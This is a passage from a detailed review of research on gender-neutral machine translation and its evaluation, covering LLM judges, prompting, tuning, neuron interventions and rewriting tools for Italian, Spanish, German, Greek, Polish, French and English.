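But this test was easier than it looks, because all the gendered outputs came from English sentences with a gender cue and all the neutral ones from sentences without one. Piergentili, Savoldi and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-as-a-judge Approach for Scalable Gender-Neutral Translation Evaluation*, later ran the classifier on the human references for the whole of GeNTE, which also include neutral translations of sentences with a cue and gendered translations of sentences without one.

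| English sentence | Gendered Italian recognised | Neutral Italian recognised |
|---|---|---|
| With a gender cue (Set-G) | 92.8% | 66.5% |
| Without a gender cue (Set-N) | 76.8% | 89.4% |

The original test covered only the combinations that now score 92.8% and 89.4%. The 76.8% score, for Italian translations that state a gender the English left open, matters most for judging translation systems. The classifier labelled 23% of these translations neutral. Most such translations use masculine generics, so the classifier labels as neutral some of the wording that the test is supposed to catch.

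The 66.5% is harder to interpret because some of the "neutral" references in Set-G aren't neutral, so the classifier may have been right about a few of them.

A classifier for Spanish or German would need its own training data. It also couldn't be used to judge whether neutral wording was appropriate, because its input doesn't include the English source.

### Asking a language model to judge

*Fine-grained Gender Control in Machine Translation with Large Language Models* (2024) used an LLM to check whether a translation gave a person the requested gender. The usual scoring method, which looks for labelled words, had skipped at least 20% of the samples. Piergentili and colleagues later used five LLMs to check whether Italian, Spanish and German translations were gender-neutral.

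They compared four prompts. Two showed the model only the translation, and two also showed the English source. In each pair, one prompt asked the model to label the whole sentence straight away. The other asked it to list every phrase that refers to a person and mark each one as masculine, feminine or neutral before labelling the sentence. All four prompts included eight worked examples.

The table shows how often GPT-4o, the best of the five models, correctly told gendered references from neutral ones.

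| Prompt | Italian | Spanish | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation only, sentence label | 75.2% | 79.4% | 87.8% |
| Translation only, phrases first | 84.3% | 89.1% | 90.7% |
| Translation and source, sentence label | 52.6% | 75.1% | 81.0% |
| Translation and source, phrases first | 90.7% | 95.1% | 91.8% |

Listing the phrases first helped in every language. The difference was largest in Italian when the model was also given the source, where GPT-4o recognised 11% of the neutral references without the list and 87% with it. Providing the source helped only when combined with the list, perhaps because the list gave the model specific phrases to check against the English.

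The best open model, Qwen 2.5 72B, reached 80.5% in Italian with the source and the list, slightly below the classifier's 81.4% on the same references. It did better in Spanish (83.0%) and German (87.5%), which had no classifier.

When the judge is given the source, it can also assess whether a gendered translation is justified. These prompts therefore had three labels: neutral, correctly gendered and wrongly gendered. This task is harder, and GPT-4o's accuracy with the phrase list dropped to 77.4% in Italian, 80.7% in Spanish and 84.2% in German.

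Many of the errors involve masculine generics. When the English had no gender cue and the Italian translation was gendered, GPT-4o detected the gender in 90% of cases, but labeled it wrong in only 52% and accepted it in the other 38%. The gap between detecting the gender and labeling it wrong was similar in Spanish (96% and 59%) but much smaller in German (88% and 81%).

A test set such as mGeNTE avoids this problem because its labels show which sentences need neutral wording, so the judge only has to decide whether the translation is neutral. Someone checking their own translations has no such labels and would have to rely on the weaker three-way judgement.

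### One translation, step by step

GPT-4 translated "Commissioner, I would like to congratulate the rapporteur" into Italian as *Commissario, vorrei congratularmi con chi ha redatto la relazione*. In *A Prompt Response to the Demand for Automatic Gender-Neutral Translation*, Savoldi, Piergentili and colleagues (2024) labelled this translation "partially neutral" by hand, and a program that judges neutrality should give it the same label.

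The judge gets a prompt with the source and the phrase list. It first finds the phrases that refer to people, then marks the gender of each one and checks that gender against the English.

| Phrase | Refers to | Gender | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissario ("Commissioner") | The person addressed | Masculine | Wrong: no cue in the English |
| vorrei congratularmi ("I would like to congratulate") | The speaker | Neutral | Correct |
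| chi ha redatto la relazione ("whoever wrote the report") | The rapporteur | Neutral | Correct |

A single gendered phrase that the English doesn't support makes the whole sentence "wrongly gendered". If the English had been "Commissioner, I would like to congratulate him", "him" would have referred to somebody else, and *Commissario* would still be wrong. A judge that only checked for a masculine word somewhere in the English would miss this error.

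Under the instructions, neutral phrases count as correct even if the English gives the person's gender. A translation that leaves out the gender in "the founder herself" is therefore labeled "neutral", and only the test set's own labels can show that it lost information.

### How often the judge agrees with people

The tests above used human translations. For the mGeNTE study, Savoldi and colleagues checked the judges on 1,000 machine translations from five models, 250 for each language. The judges used the prompt with the source and the phrase list. Native speakers labelled each translation as gendered or neutral.

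| Language | GPT-4o accuracy | GPT-4o macro-F1 | Qwen 2.5 72B accuracy | Qwen 2.5 72B macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 96% | 0.94 | 90% | 0.86 |
| Italian | 92% | 0.87 | 87% | 0.78 |
| Greek | 89% | 0.80 | 88% | 0.78 |
| German | 89% | 0.85 | 84% | 0.79 |
| All | 92% | 0.87 | 85% | 0.80 |

Qwen's overall accuracy doesn't quite fit the rest of the table, since its four languages average 87%.

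Accuracy can be misleading if one label is much more common. If 800 of the 1,000 translations were gendered, a judge that always answered "gendered" would be 80% accurate without recognising a single neutral one. Macro-F1 corrects for this. It uses two measures for each label. For "neutral", precision is the share of translations labelled neutral that really are neutral, and recall is the share of neutral translations that the judge found. They combine into

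F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for "neutral" and "gendered". The judge that always answered "gendered" would get 0.89 for "gendered" and 0 for "neutral", so its macro-F1 would be 0.44. GPT-4o's 0.87 is well above that, but its 0.80 in Greek shows that it was less reliable on at least one label there than its 89% accuracy suggests.

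A harder test gives a less flattering result. Piergentili and colleagues also ran their judges on 1,080 Italian translations by GPT-4, many of which it had produced with instructions or examples for neutral wording. None of the English sentences had a gender cue. People had labelled 740 of the translations neutral and 340 gendered or only partly neutral. The published precision (80.07%) and recall (95.00%) for GPT-4o, with the source and the phrase list, imply these counts:

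| Human label | Judge: neutral | Judge: gendered |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 703 | 37 |
| Gendered or partly neutral | 175 | 165 |

The judge found nearly all the neutral translations but also accepted as neutral 175 of the 340 that weren't fully neutral. A researcher relying on it would have reported that 81% of the translations were neutral, when the true figure was 69%. The classifier made similar mistakes, accepting 181 of the 340.

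The paper doesn't report which translations the judge wrongly accepted as neutral. They were probably partly neutral ones, since a single masculine article or adjective is easy to miss among neutral phrases. If so, the judge is least reliable for systems that produce mostly neutral wording but often leave a few gendered words. Checking a sample by hand is therefore worthwhile when comparing such systems, especially if their scores are close.

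GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 both date from 2024, and current models may well be better judges. Savoldi and colleagues published their hand-labelled translations, so it is fairly easy to test a newer judge. They warn that a company can change or withdraw a closed model such as GPT-4o, which makes scores from different years hard to compare. Qwen avoids this problem because anyone can keep a copy, but it is less accurate.

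Wróblewska and Żuk adapted the approach by having an LLM score English-to-Polish translations for inclusivity instead of labelling them neutral or gendered. Its scores were lower than a human evaluator's and correlated with them only moderately (0.52, where 1 would be a perfect match). To check Italian e-learning texts, Piergentili's 2026 thesis adds a label for sentences that mention no people.

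### What a single label hides

A sentence-level label doesn't show when a translation is partly neutral. The translation with *Commissario* makes only one unsupported assumption about gender, but it gets the same label as one that also uses the masculine *il relatore* for the rapporteur.

This can hide differences between systems. Suppose two systems each translate ten sentences that mention two people of unknown gender. One neutralises one person in every sentence, and the other neutralises both people in five sentences and neither in the other five. Each has neutralised 10 of the 20 people, but the sentence-level scores are 0% and 50%.

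The strict label makes sense, because leaving the rapporteur's gender open does not help a Commissioner who is a woman. It is useful for judging whether a translation is ready to use, but much less useful for finding out whether a system is improving or which words it translates poorly.

Sentences that need both gendered and neutral wording are another problem. For the earlier example "Mr Skinner thanked the interpreters", a system might write *Il signor Skinner ha ringraziato gli interpreti*, where only the masculine *gli* has no support in the English. Under the judge's instructions, a sentence is "correctly gendered" if it has masculine phrases and the English has matching cues, but the instructions don't cover cases where the cue applies to only one of the people. mGeNTE has no such sentences, so checking the judge on it doesn't show how the judge would handle them.

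The phrase list could solve both problems, because a program could use it to count the people whose gender the translation handles correctly and report that figure beside the sentence score. But Piergentili and colleagues checked only the sentence labels, because mGeNTE doesn't have human labels for every phrase about a person. A judge can reach the right sentence label even if its list is faulty, for example if it finds one masculine noun and misses another, so the 92% doesn't apply to the phrases.

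### Neutral doesn't mean acceptable

Translating "I am happy" as *Sono triste* ("I am sad") is gender-neutral, because *triste* has the same form for men and women, but it changes the meaning. Savoldi and colleagues use this example in their 2024 study to explain why they scored neutrality separately from acceptability, which covers whether a translation keeps the meaning and reads fluently.

Three Italian speakers familiar with neutral language first labelled each translation neutral, partly neutral or gendered. They then rated the neutralised ones on a four-point scale from acceptable to unacceptable. On the 10% of translations that all three judged, agreement about neutrality was 0.89, where 1 is perfect, and all the disagreements were oversights. Agreement about acceptability was only 0.48, on a different measure that accounts for how far apart the ratings are.

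The annotators disagreed, for example, about a sentence on the murder of journalists and human rights activists. GPT-4 had written *persone che lavorano nel giornalismo e persone attive nella difesa dei diritti umani* ("people who work in journalism and people active in the defence of human rights"). Two annotators found the repeated "people" awkward; one rated the wording somewhat acceptable and the other somewhat unacceptable. The third rated it unacceptable, partly because someone can work in journalism without being a journalist.

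The third objection is the most serious because it concerns the sentence's meaning. In the earlier example, *chi ha redatto la relazione* also changes the meaning, since a rapporteur presents a report but didn't necessarily write it. The annotators rated that translation "somewhat acceptable". Replacing *Commissario* with a neutral form of address would make it fully neutral but wouldn't correct the error in meaning.

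Adding the two scores together would hide such problems. Suppose one system produces 90 neutral translations out of 100, 50 of them acceptable, and another produces 70, 65 of them acceptable. The first looks better on neutrality, but the second gives users more usable translations. *Gender-Neutral Rewriting in Italian* (Piergentili, Savoldi and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar trade-off in training data, which developers can optimise for neutrality or for keeping the meaning. Wróblewska and Żuk also found that inclusivity and translation quality behaved as separate dimensions in Polish.

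Acceptability is harder to assess automatically. General quality metrics tend to give neutral wording lower scores, and an LLM judge would need to be checked against human ratings. Those ratings would need to come from several people, since even experts often disagree. A better check would also treat mistakes in meaning separately from clumsy phrasing, because readers can tolerate a repeated *persone* more easily than a false statement about who wrote a report.

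## Can translation systems produce neutral wording when asked?

Large language models can write neutral translations on request, but none of the models tested so far does it reliably. When researchers gave GPT-4 three examples, it avoided marking gender in 65 to 70% of Italian translations that called for neutral wording. In a larger test, five open models nearly always identified which English sentences needed neutral wording, but often translated them with gendered wording.

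### From placeholder tags to prompts

A dedicated translation model doesn't take instructions, so developers have to train it to avoid marking gender. In 2020, Saunders, Sallis and Byrne gave a translation model extra training on a small set of artificial sentences, with placeholder tags where an article or noun ending would normally show gender. Somebody still had to replace the tags with real words, and Savoldi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that what the model learned didn't generalise.

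Users can describe the wording they want to a large language model or show it examples. Savoldi and colleagues tested this on English sentences from Set-N, the half of GeNTE without gender cues. They first had Amazon Translate, DeepL and GPT-4 translate the sentences into Italian without any instruction about gender. Only about 3% of the translations in their sample contained any neutral wording, and it was mostly accidental.

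They then gave GPT-4 three kinds of prompt, each with three example sentences. In one example, "the writers" becomes *gli scrittori* in the gendered translation and *chi scrive* ("those who write") in the neutral one.

| Prompt | What each example shows |
|---|---|
| Contrast | The English sentence, a gendered translation and a neutral translation |
| Reasoning from the English | Which English phrases could become gendered, how to reword each one, then the neutral translation |
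| Reasoning from the Italian | A gendered translation, which of its phrases mark gender, how to reword each one, then the neutral translation |

The three annotators checked 200 translations for each prompt. With every prompt, about 65 to 70% were fully neutral and about another 15% partly neutral. Reasoning from the English did slightly worse than the other two prompts. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 benefits from seeing a gendered translation to compare with the neutral one. The contrast prompt worked about as well as reasoning from the Italian, although it was less than half as long.

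To check whether GPT-4 was just copying replacements from the examples, the researchers wrote two versions of each prompt. The examples in one version used words that were common in the test sentences, such as "everyone" and "politicians". The other version used words that never appeared there, such as "writers" and "musicians". The neutrality rates were about the same, so GPT-4 had learned something more general than a list of replacements. However, all the examples came from institutional text, as did the test sentences, so the result doesn't show that these examples would help as much with conversation.

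### How many of the translations were good?

The annotators rated just over 60% of the neutralised translations produced with the best prompts as fully acceptable, and another 20 to 30% as borderline. They liked *spetta all'autorità giudiziaria* ("lies with the judicial authority"), for instance, as a translation of "lies with the judges".

These percentages exclude translations with no neutral wording. GPT-4 neutralised at least part of 80 to 85% of sentences, so the annotators fully accepted the neutral wording in about half of all sentences. Some of those sentences still marked another person's gender.

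The annotators rated only the parts of each sentence that needed neutral wording. In ordinary translation, GPT-4 had a BLEU score of 25.1, compared with 30.8 for DeepL and 31.0 for Amazon, both dedicated translation systems. A user who chose GPT-4 for neutral wording might therefore have lost some quality in the rest of the text.

A more serious limitation is that every test sentence called for neutral wording, so the study couldn't show whether GPT-4, with the same prompts, would have kept the gender in a sentence about "the founder herself".

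### Five models, four prompts and four languages

*mGeNTE* (Savoldi, Cupin and colleagues, 2025) tested the translation of sentences with and without gender cues into Italian, Spanish, German and Greek.

The researchers started with ten open models and dropped five that translated poorly, especially into Greek, or didn't keep to the required format. One of the dropped models was a version of TowerInstruct, which is tuned for translation. The remaining five were Gemma 2 9B, Phi 4 14B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

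The full prompt had four parts:

- **Role:** the model is a translator who specialises in gender-neutral language.
- **Task definition:** use gendered wording if the English indicates a person's gender and neutral wording if it doesn't.
- **Guidelines:** use neutral synonyms, collective nouns and rephrasing, and avoid masculine generics, neomorphemes and paired forms.
- **Examples:** two gendered translations and two neutral ones.

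Every prompt included a task definition, which specified when to use neutral wording, and examples of how to do it. The four set-ups differed in whether they added the role, the guidelines, both, or neither.

For each sentence, the model first had to write a label, "gendered" or "neutral", and then the translation. This tested both whether the model recognised which wording the sentence called for and whether it produced that wording. With 1,500 sentences per language, the experiment generated about 120,000 labels and translations. GPT-4o judged the translations and counted one as neutral only if it left everyone's gender open.

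### Recognising the need for neutral wording

The models were good at choosing the label. The table gives their macro-F1 scores, averaged over the four set-ups, where 1 is perfect.

| Model | German | Greek | Spanish | Italian | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | about 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
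| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Phi 4 14B | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

Qwen's German score is estimated from its average. The set-up barely affected any of these scores. The weakest result was Phi 4's in Greek, where it recognised fewer than 75% of the sentences that needed neutral wording.

These scores are less impressive than they look because, as discussed earlier, checking for a short list of words such as "he", "Mrs" and "sister" would be enough to sort most mGeNTE sentences correctly. The models may have done little more than that.

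### Producing it

The translations were much less consistent. All the models usually produced the right gender when the English had a gender cue, but they were much less reliable at producing a neutral translation when it had none. Savoldi and colleagues show the full results only in charts, but they describe the main patterns in the text.

A correct label often didn't lead to a matching translation. After writing "gendered", the models almost always wrote a gendered translation, but after writing "neutral", in many cases they wrote a neutral one less than half the time. If a model correctly labelled 90 out of 100 sentences as "neutral" but followed fewer than half of those labels, fewer than 45 sentences would get the neutral translation they needed. The main exceptions were Qwen in Spanish and German and Phi 4 in German, where label and translation matched more often.

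Qwen had the best overall results for neutral translation. Llama 3.3 70B was the next best in Spanish and Italian, and the much smaller Phi 4 was the next best in German and Greek. Recognition results did not predict this ranking well, since Llama 3.3 70B had the highest label score in every language.

The models produced neutral translations most often when the prompt included both the role and the guidelines, and least often when it included neither. The large models gained the most from these additions. Without them, Llama 3.3 70B did no better than the small models, while Qwen still did fairly well.

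### What explains the gap?

Part of the gap arises because choosing a label means picking one of two words, while a neutral translation may require changes throughout the sentence. Italian Set-N sentences have an average of 2.9 gendered words each. If a model avoided marking gender on each word 80% of the time, independently of the others, about 53% of its sentences would be fully neutral. In German, with 1.8 gendered words per sentence, the figure would be 67%. Real sentences are less simple because one change can neutralise several words, but a model can still improve on individual words without getting many whole sentences right.

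The models did better in German and Spanish than in Italian and Greek. The number of gendered words per sentence doesn't fully explain this, because Greek has fewer than Spanish. General translation quality was also lower in Greek (0.83 on a learned metric, compared with 0.95 to 0.96 for the other three languages), but that can't explain the Italian results, since quality in Italian was as high as in Spanish.

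Piergentili suggests that the models may have been trained on more neutral wording in some languages than in others. Germany, for example, has had a long public debate about inclusive language. The explanation is plausible, but nobody has counted how often neutral wording appears in these models' training data.

GPT-4o's mistakes as the judge could also affect the comparison. It was less accurate in Greek than in Spanish, and in the earlier Italian test it accepted as neutral many translations that people had labelled gendered or only partly neutral. The true rates of neutral translation could therefore be even lower than the charts show.

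### Which parts of the prompt mattered

Savoldi and colleagues also studied how Qwen used its prompt. They used an attribution method, which estimates how much each token in the prompt contributed to the output. A model represents every token as a list of numbers. The method calculates how much the model's scores for its chosen output would change if those numbers changed slightly:

contribution of token *i* = | *eᵢ* · ∂*L*/∂*eᵢ* |

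Here *eᵢ* is the list of numbers for prompt token *i*, and *L* is the sum of the model's scores for the output tokens in either the label or the whole answer. The researchers then counted how often each part of the prompt supplied one of the ten tokens with the largest contributions.

The analysis of the label covered about 4,000 answers in which Qwen had chosen correctly. The task definition contributed by far the most to the choice. This fits the finding that recognition hardly varied between the four set-ups, since all four included the definition. When the English sentence had a gender cue, words such as "he" and "her" were often among the top ten contributors. When it had none, the sentence contributed very little.

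The researchers conclude that Qwen had learned a shortcut, choosing "gendered" when it found a cue word and "neutral" when it didn't. This works well on mGeNTE, but it would fail if the cue were in another sentence or if "his" referred to employers in general.

For the translations, the researchers left out the English sentence because it always contributes the most. They used only sentences that needed neutral wording and had language experts check whether each translation was fully neutral or fully gendered. Of the remaining parts, the guidelines, the task definition and the Italian, Spanish, German or Greek side of the two neutral examples contributed the most.

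The label contributed about as much to gendered translations as to neutral ones. Correctly writing "neutral" therefore did little to make Qwen's next words neutral, which helps to explain the gap.

This analysis covers only one model, and the formula does not distinguish tokens that made the output more likely from those that made it less likely. It also measures contributions to the whole answer, although only a few words in it may concern gender. The evidence is strongest for the guidelines, because the models also produced fewer neutral translations when the researchers removed the role and the guidelines. The main experiment never removed the examples, so their effect is less certain. Still, a user who wants neutral Italian would do well to include both an instruction and some neutral Italian sentences in the prompt.

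### The Italian CALAMITA results

CALAMITA is a set of tests of language models' abilities in Italian. Its section on gender, introduced in *GFG -- Gender-Fair Generation* (2024), includes translation from English as well as finding and rewriting gendered phrases in Italian. *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* (Nissim, Croce and colleagues, 2025) reports results for four open models.

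The models' automatic scores on GeNTE translations ranged from 0.56 to 0.61, but this does not mean they handled more than half the sentences correctly. In a hand check of 50 translations by Llama 3.1 70B, only 6% were inclusive and 82% were fully gendered.

The automatic score may explain the difference. If it covers both halves of GeNTE and uses the classifier described earlier, a system that always marked gender would score about 0.58. It would get credit for nearly all the sentences with a gender cue. It would also get credit for 23% of the sentences without one, because the classifier mistakes that share of their gendered translations for neutral. The published scores would then provide almost no evidence that the models can write neutrally.

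The hand check's 6% would also be an underestimate if half of the 50 sentences had a gender cue, because gendered translations of those would be right. But 6% of 50 is three translations, which would be only 12% of the 25 sentences that called for neutral wording, still far below GPT-4's 65 to 70%. Both the models and the prompts differed, so the comparison doesn't show which caused the gap.

Llama 3.1 70B also relied heavily on *persona*, which appeared in about half of its few inclusive GeNTE translations. When rewriting Italian text, it consistently replaced masculine generics with phrases built on *persona*. In one case, *ricercatori* ("researchers") became *persone che lavorano* ("people who work"), which omits that they do research. About 21% of the rewritten sentences lost some information.

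The examples in the prompt may have encouraged this habit, since they contained 61% of the model's rewordings. Examples showing a range of techniques might produce more varied wording, but Nissim and colleagues didn't test that.

The model did better when the prompt asked for neomorphemes. Of these translations, 46% were fully inclusive, although the model also put the new endings on words that didn't need them. A neomorpheme usually changes only the end of a word, so the model can keep its usual sentence, whereas neutral wording often requires a different one.

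### Training a model to do it

Instruction tuning is an alternative to long prompts. Developers train an existing model on many examples of a request and a good response. Wróblewska and Żuk did this for Polish, using texts that people had rewritten. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original model unchanged.

They tested both translation and proofreading, in which the model rewrites a Polish text in inclusive language. Most of the changes in their data were masculine-feminine pairs, so the results are only indirect evidence about neutral wording.

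Tuning worked very well for proofreading. It raised the best model, Bielik-11B, from 0.5 to 68.7 on a scale of 0 to 100 that measures whether the model made the right changes. Prompts with examples or detailed guidelines never got the untuned model above about 3.

The results for translation are mixed. The table shows Bielik's BLEU scores on translations written by people.

| Version of Bielik-11B | English to Polish | Polish to English |
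|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 41.5 | 47.6 |
| Untuned, with guidelines and examples | 43.0 | 48.3 |
| Tuned on human translations | 34.3 | 55.2 |
| Tuned on a larger set, partly machine-translated | 34.3 | 57.3 |

Tuning improved translation into English, which marks little gender, but lowered the scores for translation into Polish. BLEU's tendency to penalise rewording is a weaker explanation here because the Polish reference translations were also inclusive. Wróblewska and Żuk attribute the lower scores to the small amount of human-translated data, about 2,500 sentence pairs from European legal acts. But the BLEU score into Polish was no higher with the larger set, which had more than 20,000 training examples.

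They conclude that tuning can improve inclusivity without reducing overall translation quality. The evidence that it improves inclusivity is weak, because their human evaluation compares translations with high and low BLEU scores rather than tuned and untuned models. It therefore doesn't show whether tuning made the Polish translations more inclusive. Tuning did little damage to the model's general knowledge, as its score on a Polish exam benchmark only fell from 56.6% to 55.9% after it was tuned for translation.

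Nobody appears to have published a similar experiment on fully neutral translation into Italian or Spanish. The Polish proofreading results suggest that one would be worth trying if there were enough good examples.

### Changing the model's neurons

Researchers have also tried to control gender by changing what happens inside a model. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) applies this approach to neurons, units that each produce a number for every token the model processes. The models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, rewrote English sentences in a masculine, feminine or neutral form rather than translating them.

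The researchers first looked for neurons that were more active for one kind of sentence than for the other two. One of their three measures was the standardised difference

*d* = (mean activity for this kind − mean activity for the others) ÷ √(average of the two variances)

A neuron with a high *d* for neutral sentences responds strongly to words such as "they" and "person". To steer the model towards neutral wording, the researchers switched off the masculine and feminine neurons and left the neutral ones on, while still asking for a neutral sentence in the prompt.

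Neutral wording was the hardest to control. Tests on two sets of sentences measured the change in neutral words as a share of all words in the output. For Qwen, the share rose by 0.22 percentage points on one set, or about one extra neutral word in every 450 words, and fell by 0.01 points on the other. For Llama, it fell by 0.31 points on one set and didn't change on the other.

Human ratings were more positive. Two annotators found the requested gender form in 94 to 99% of outputs with the method, up from 85 to 87% without it. These figures combine all three forms, so they don't show how much the method helped with neutral sentences. One annotator thought the meaning was kept in 86% of cases with the method and 93% without it.

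Even a clear success in English wouldn't show that the method could help with translation into a language like Italian, where strengthening a few neutral words might not be enough.

### Are newer models better?

These prompting and tuning experiments all used models older than those in use in December 2026. A search found no test of whether current models can translate neutrally when asked, so the gap between recognising and producing neutral wording is unmeasured for them.

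Recent studies of gender in translation don't measure whether systems can produce neutral wording when asked. Murillo and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, the latter with its reasoning set to the minimum, but their scores measure how strongly the systems favour masculine forms in ordinary translation. Manna and colleagues published their latest results in November 2026, but their bias measure counts only masculine and feminine forms.

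Results may improve, since the larger models in the 2025 experiment made better use of detailed instructions and newer models can reason before they answer. A model could draft an ordinary translation, find the words that mark gender and replace them, as one of the 2024 prompts asked GPT-4 to do. This needs testing, because the 2025 models did not always produce neutral wording when they recognised that it was needed.

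Such a test would take fairly little work, because the mGeNTE sentences and the judge's prompts are public. The main risk is that newer models may have been trained on the sentences and their neutral translations, so researchers should add new sentences, ideally from conversation as well as official text. They should also have people check a sample of the translations for meaning as well as gender.

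## Should neutral wording be added after translation, and who should choose it?

A second program can make a finished translation neutral, but it also needs the English original to identify which gendered words to keep. In a test on Italian, the best model turned 89% of gendered sentences into neutral ones, according to an automatic judge. Staff at an Italian company that worked with researchers on such a tool wanted it to suggest wordings and leave the decision to the writer.

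The two-step route starts with an ordinary translation. A program then rewrites only the words that give a person a gender the source doesn't support. For example, a system would probably translate "The founder herself thanked the volunteers" as *La fondatrice stessa ha ringraziato i volontari*. The feminine *fondatrice* is right because of "herself", but nothing supports the masculine *i volontari*. The rewriter should change only the end, perhaps to *chi ha fatto volontariato* ("those who volunteered"). It needs the English sentence to do this, because the Italian alone doesn't show which gendered noun the source supports.

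The main advantage of adding neutral wording after translation is that users can keep a good translation system. In the tests described earlier, GPT-4 could write neutral Italian but scored lower than DeepL on ordinary translation. Piergentili proposed combining a standard translation system with a rewriter but tested only the rewriting, so the evidence for the combination comes from separate studies of its parts.

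### Rewriting into English is mostly about pronouns

Turkish is a genderless language, so a system translating its pronoun *o* into English often has to guess between "he" and "she". Rarrick, Naik and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Gender Bias in the Translation of Gender-Neutral Languages into English*, explain when a program can make a translation gender-neutral without checking the source. If pronouns are the only gendered words in the English, and no outside context gives anyone's gender, nothing in the Turkish can have justified the pronouns' gender, so the program can replace them all with neutral wording.

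"She gave him her umbrella" becomes "They gave them their umbrella". The program has to choose between "them" and "their" for each "her", and change verbs such as "was" to "were". The result is neutral, but it is no longer clear how many people there are or who owns the umbrella.

Simple programs can add neutral wording after translation. *NeuTral Rewriter* (2021) used hand-written rules to create training examples for a neural model, which did better than the rules. On Turkish-English sentences where only pronouns had to change, an older rule-based program produced exactly the expected sentence 96% of the time.

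Gendered nouns make the task much harder. In *GATE X-E*, Rarrick, Naik and colleagues (2024) collected 1,259 to 1,832 examples for each of four source languages. They gave GPT-4 the source text and its English translation, and had it rewrite the translation in neutral wording. The table shows how often the rewrite exactly matched the human one. The ranges cover translations that originally used feminine, masculine or mixed forms.

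| Source language | Only pronouns mark gender | Gendered nouns involved |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 98–99% | 45–63% |
| Finnish | 97–98% | 53–57% |
| Hungarian | 97–99% | 56–76% |
| Persian | 96–98% | 54–58% |

To decide whether to change a noun, GPT-4 had to compare the translation with the source sentence. "He asked his sister if she would visit" can be a translation of a Turkish sentence with *kardeş* ("sibling") or *kız kardeş* ("sister"), and "sister" should become "sibling" only in the first case. For Turkish, about half of the errors in these neutral versions were nouns that GPT-4 should have changed but didn't.

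Exact matching makes the results look somewhat worse than they are. For "Mr President", GPT-4 sometimes wrote "Chairperson" where the human version had "Honored President", and the scoring counted this as wrong. But GPT-4 also made real errors, such as changing "the man has something under his coat" to "the man has something under their coat", although the person was a man in the source.

### A French system that swaps nouns

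French and Italian nouns for people usually mark gender, so most rewriting into these languages resembles the harder English cases. *GeNRe* deals with one part of the problem, masculine plurals such as *les lecteurs* ("the readers"). Its rule-based version works in three steps:

1. It looks up the masculine noun in a dictionary of 315 collective nouns and finds *lectorat* ("readership").
2. It finds the words that agree with the old noun.
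3. It replaces the noun and article, then changes the other words to match.

*Les lecteurs assidus financent le journal* ("Avid readers fund the newspaper") becomes *Le lectorat assidu finance le journal*. The noun, article, adjective and verb all change from plural to singular.

The dictionary is less useful than its 315 entries suggest. The researchers added 164 of them by searching for words ending in *-phonie*, such as *anglophonie*, which can replace *les anglophones* (English speakers). But *les anglophones* is already the same for men and women, so replacing it helps only when another word, such as an adjective, marks gender.

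To test the system, the researchers neutralised 500 sentences by hand, half from Wikipedia and half from Europarl. They also trained two small language models, T5 and M2M100, on the rules' output and tried three prompts with Claude 3 Opus. The table shows the word error rate (lower is better), which is the number of word changes needed to turn the output into the human version, divided by the number of words in the human version.

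| Method | Wikipedia | Europarl |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 12.6% | 12.4% |
| Rules | 4.0% | 3.8% |
| T5 | 6.7% | 4.3% |
| M2M100 | 6.6% | 4.2% |
| Claude, choosing its own nouns | 13.9% | 10.7% |
| Claude, given the dictionary's nouns | 4.7% | 4.2% |
| Claude, correcting the rules' output | 11.3% | 9.0% |

The human versions used collective nouns, so Claude would lose points for any other good neutral wording. But some of its choices were plainly wrong. When choosing its own nouns, it replaced *marchands* ("merchants") with *négoce* ("trade"), so the sentence said that a Swedish king owed money to trade. When correcting the rules' output, it once changed *la rébellion cachée* ("the hidden rebellion") back to *les rebelles cachés*, which has a masculine adjective.

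The rules also made mistakes, mostly in agreement. They left the plural verb *veulent* ("want") after a singular collective noun, an error that M2M100 corrected. Switching to a collective noun can also change the meaning. In a sentence about Niger's army losing a vehicle, the rules turned "soldiers" into "the army", so the army appeared to have destroyed its own vehicle.

If *GeNRe* finds no noun from its dictionary in a sentence, it treats the sentence as already neutral and returns it unchanged. It would therefore keep the masculine adjective in *Je suis content* ("I'm glad", said by a man). Since it processes only the French text, it can't determine whether *les danseurs* ("the dancers") in a translation were all men in the original.

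### Rewriting whole sentences in Italian

In 2025, Piergentili and colleagues tested a wider range of rewording on the 750 gendered Italian sentences in mGeNTE's Set-N, whose English source sentences don't indicate gender. In their example, almost every word is masculine in *Tutti i senatori sono stati informati* ("All the senators have been informed"). The reworded sentence is *Ogni membro del Senato ha ricevuto l'informazione* ("Every member of the Senate has received the information").

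The prompts contained eight examples, with either a short instruction or detailed guidelines, in Italian or English. GPT-4o classified each result as neutral or not. BERTScore, which compares the meanings of two texts, measured how close each result stayed to the original. Neutral versions by human translators scored 0.933 on average, and the researchers treated any score above 0.879 as within the normal human range.

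GPT-4.1 was the only model that did well on both measures, with 89.07% of its sentences neutral and a BERTScore of 0.931. Prompt length and language made no consistent difference. Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 32B and Phi 4 neutralised more sentences than Inclusively, an existing Italian rewriter, but far fewer than GPT-4.1. Models specialised in Italian mostly failed to neutralise sentences and also changed them too much. In the CALAMITA tests, Nissim and colleagues likewise found that Minerva 7B, one of these Italian models, mostly kept masculine forms.

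The 89% is approximate because GPT-4o was given only the Italian, and with the same prompt it had correctly labelled 84% of Italian reference translations. BERTScore is also a weak measure here because it gives unchanged sentences a perfect score. The smaller Qwen3 models scored well on meaning partly because they changed very little.

The test also contained no sentences in which the translation should keep the gender marking. GPT-4.1 may be just as good at removing the feminine from *la fondatrice stessa* when the English says "herself" and the feminine is correct.

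### More neutral or closer in meaning?

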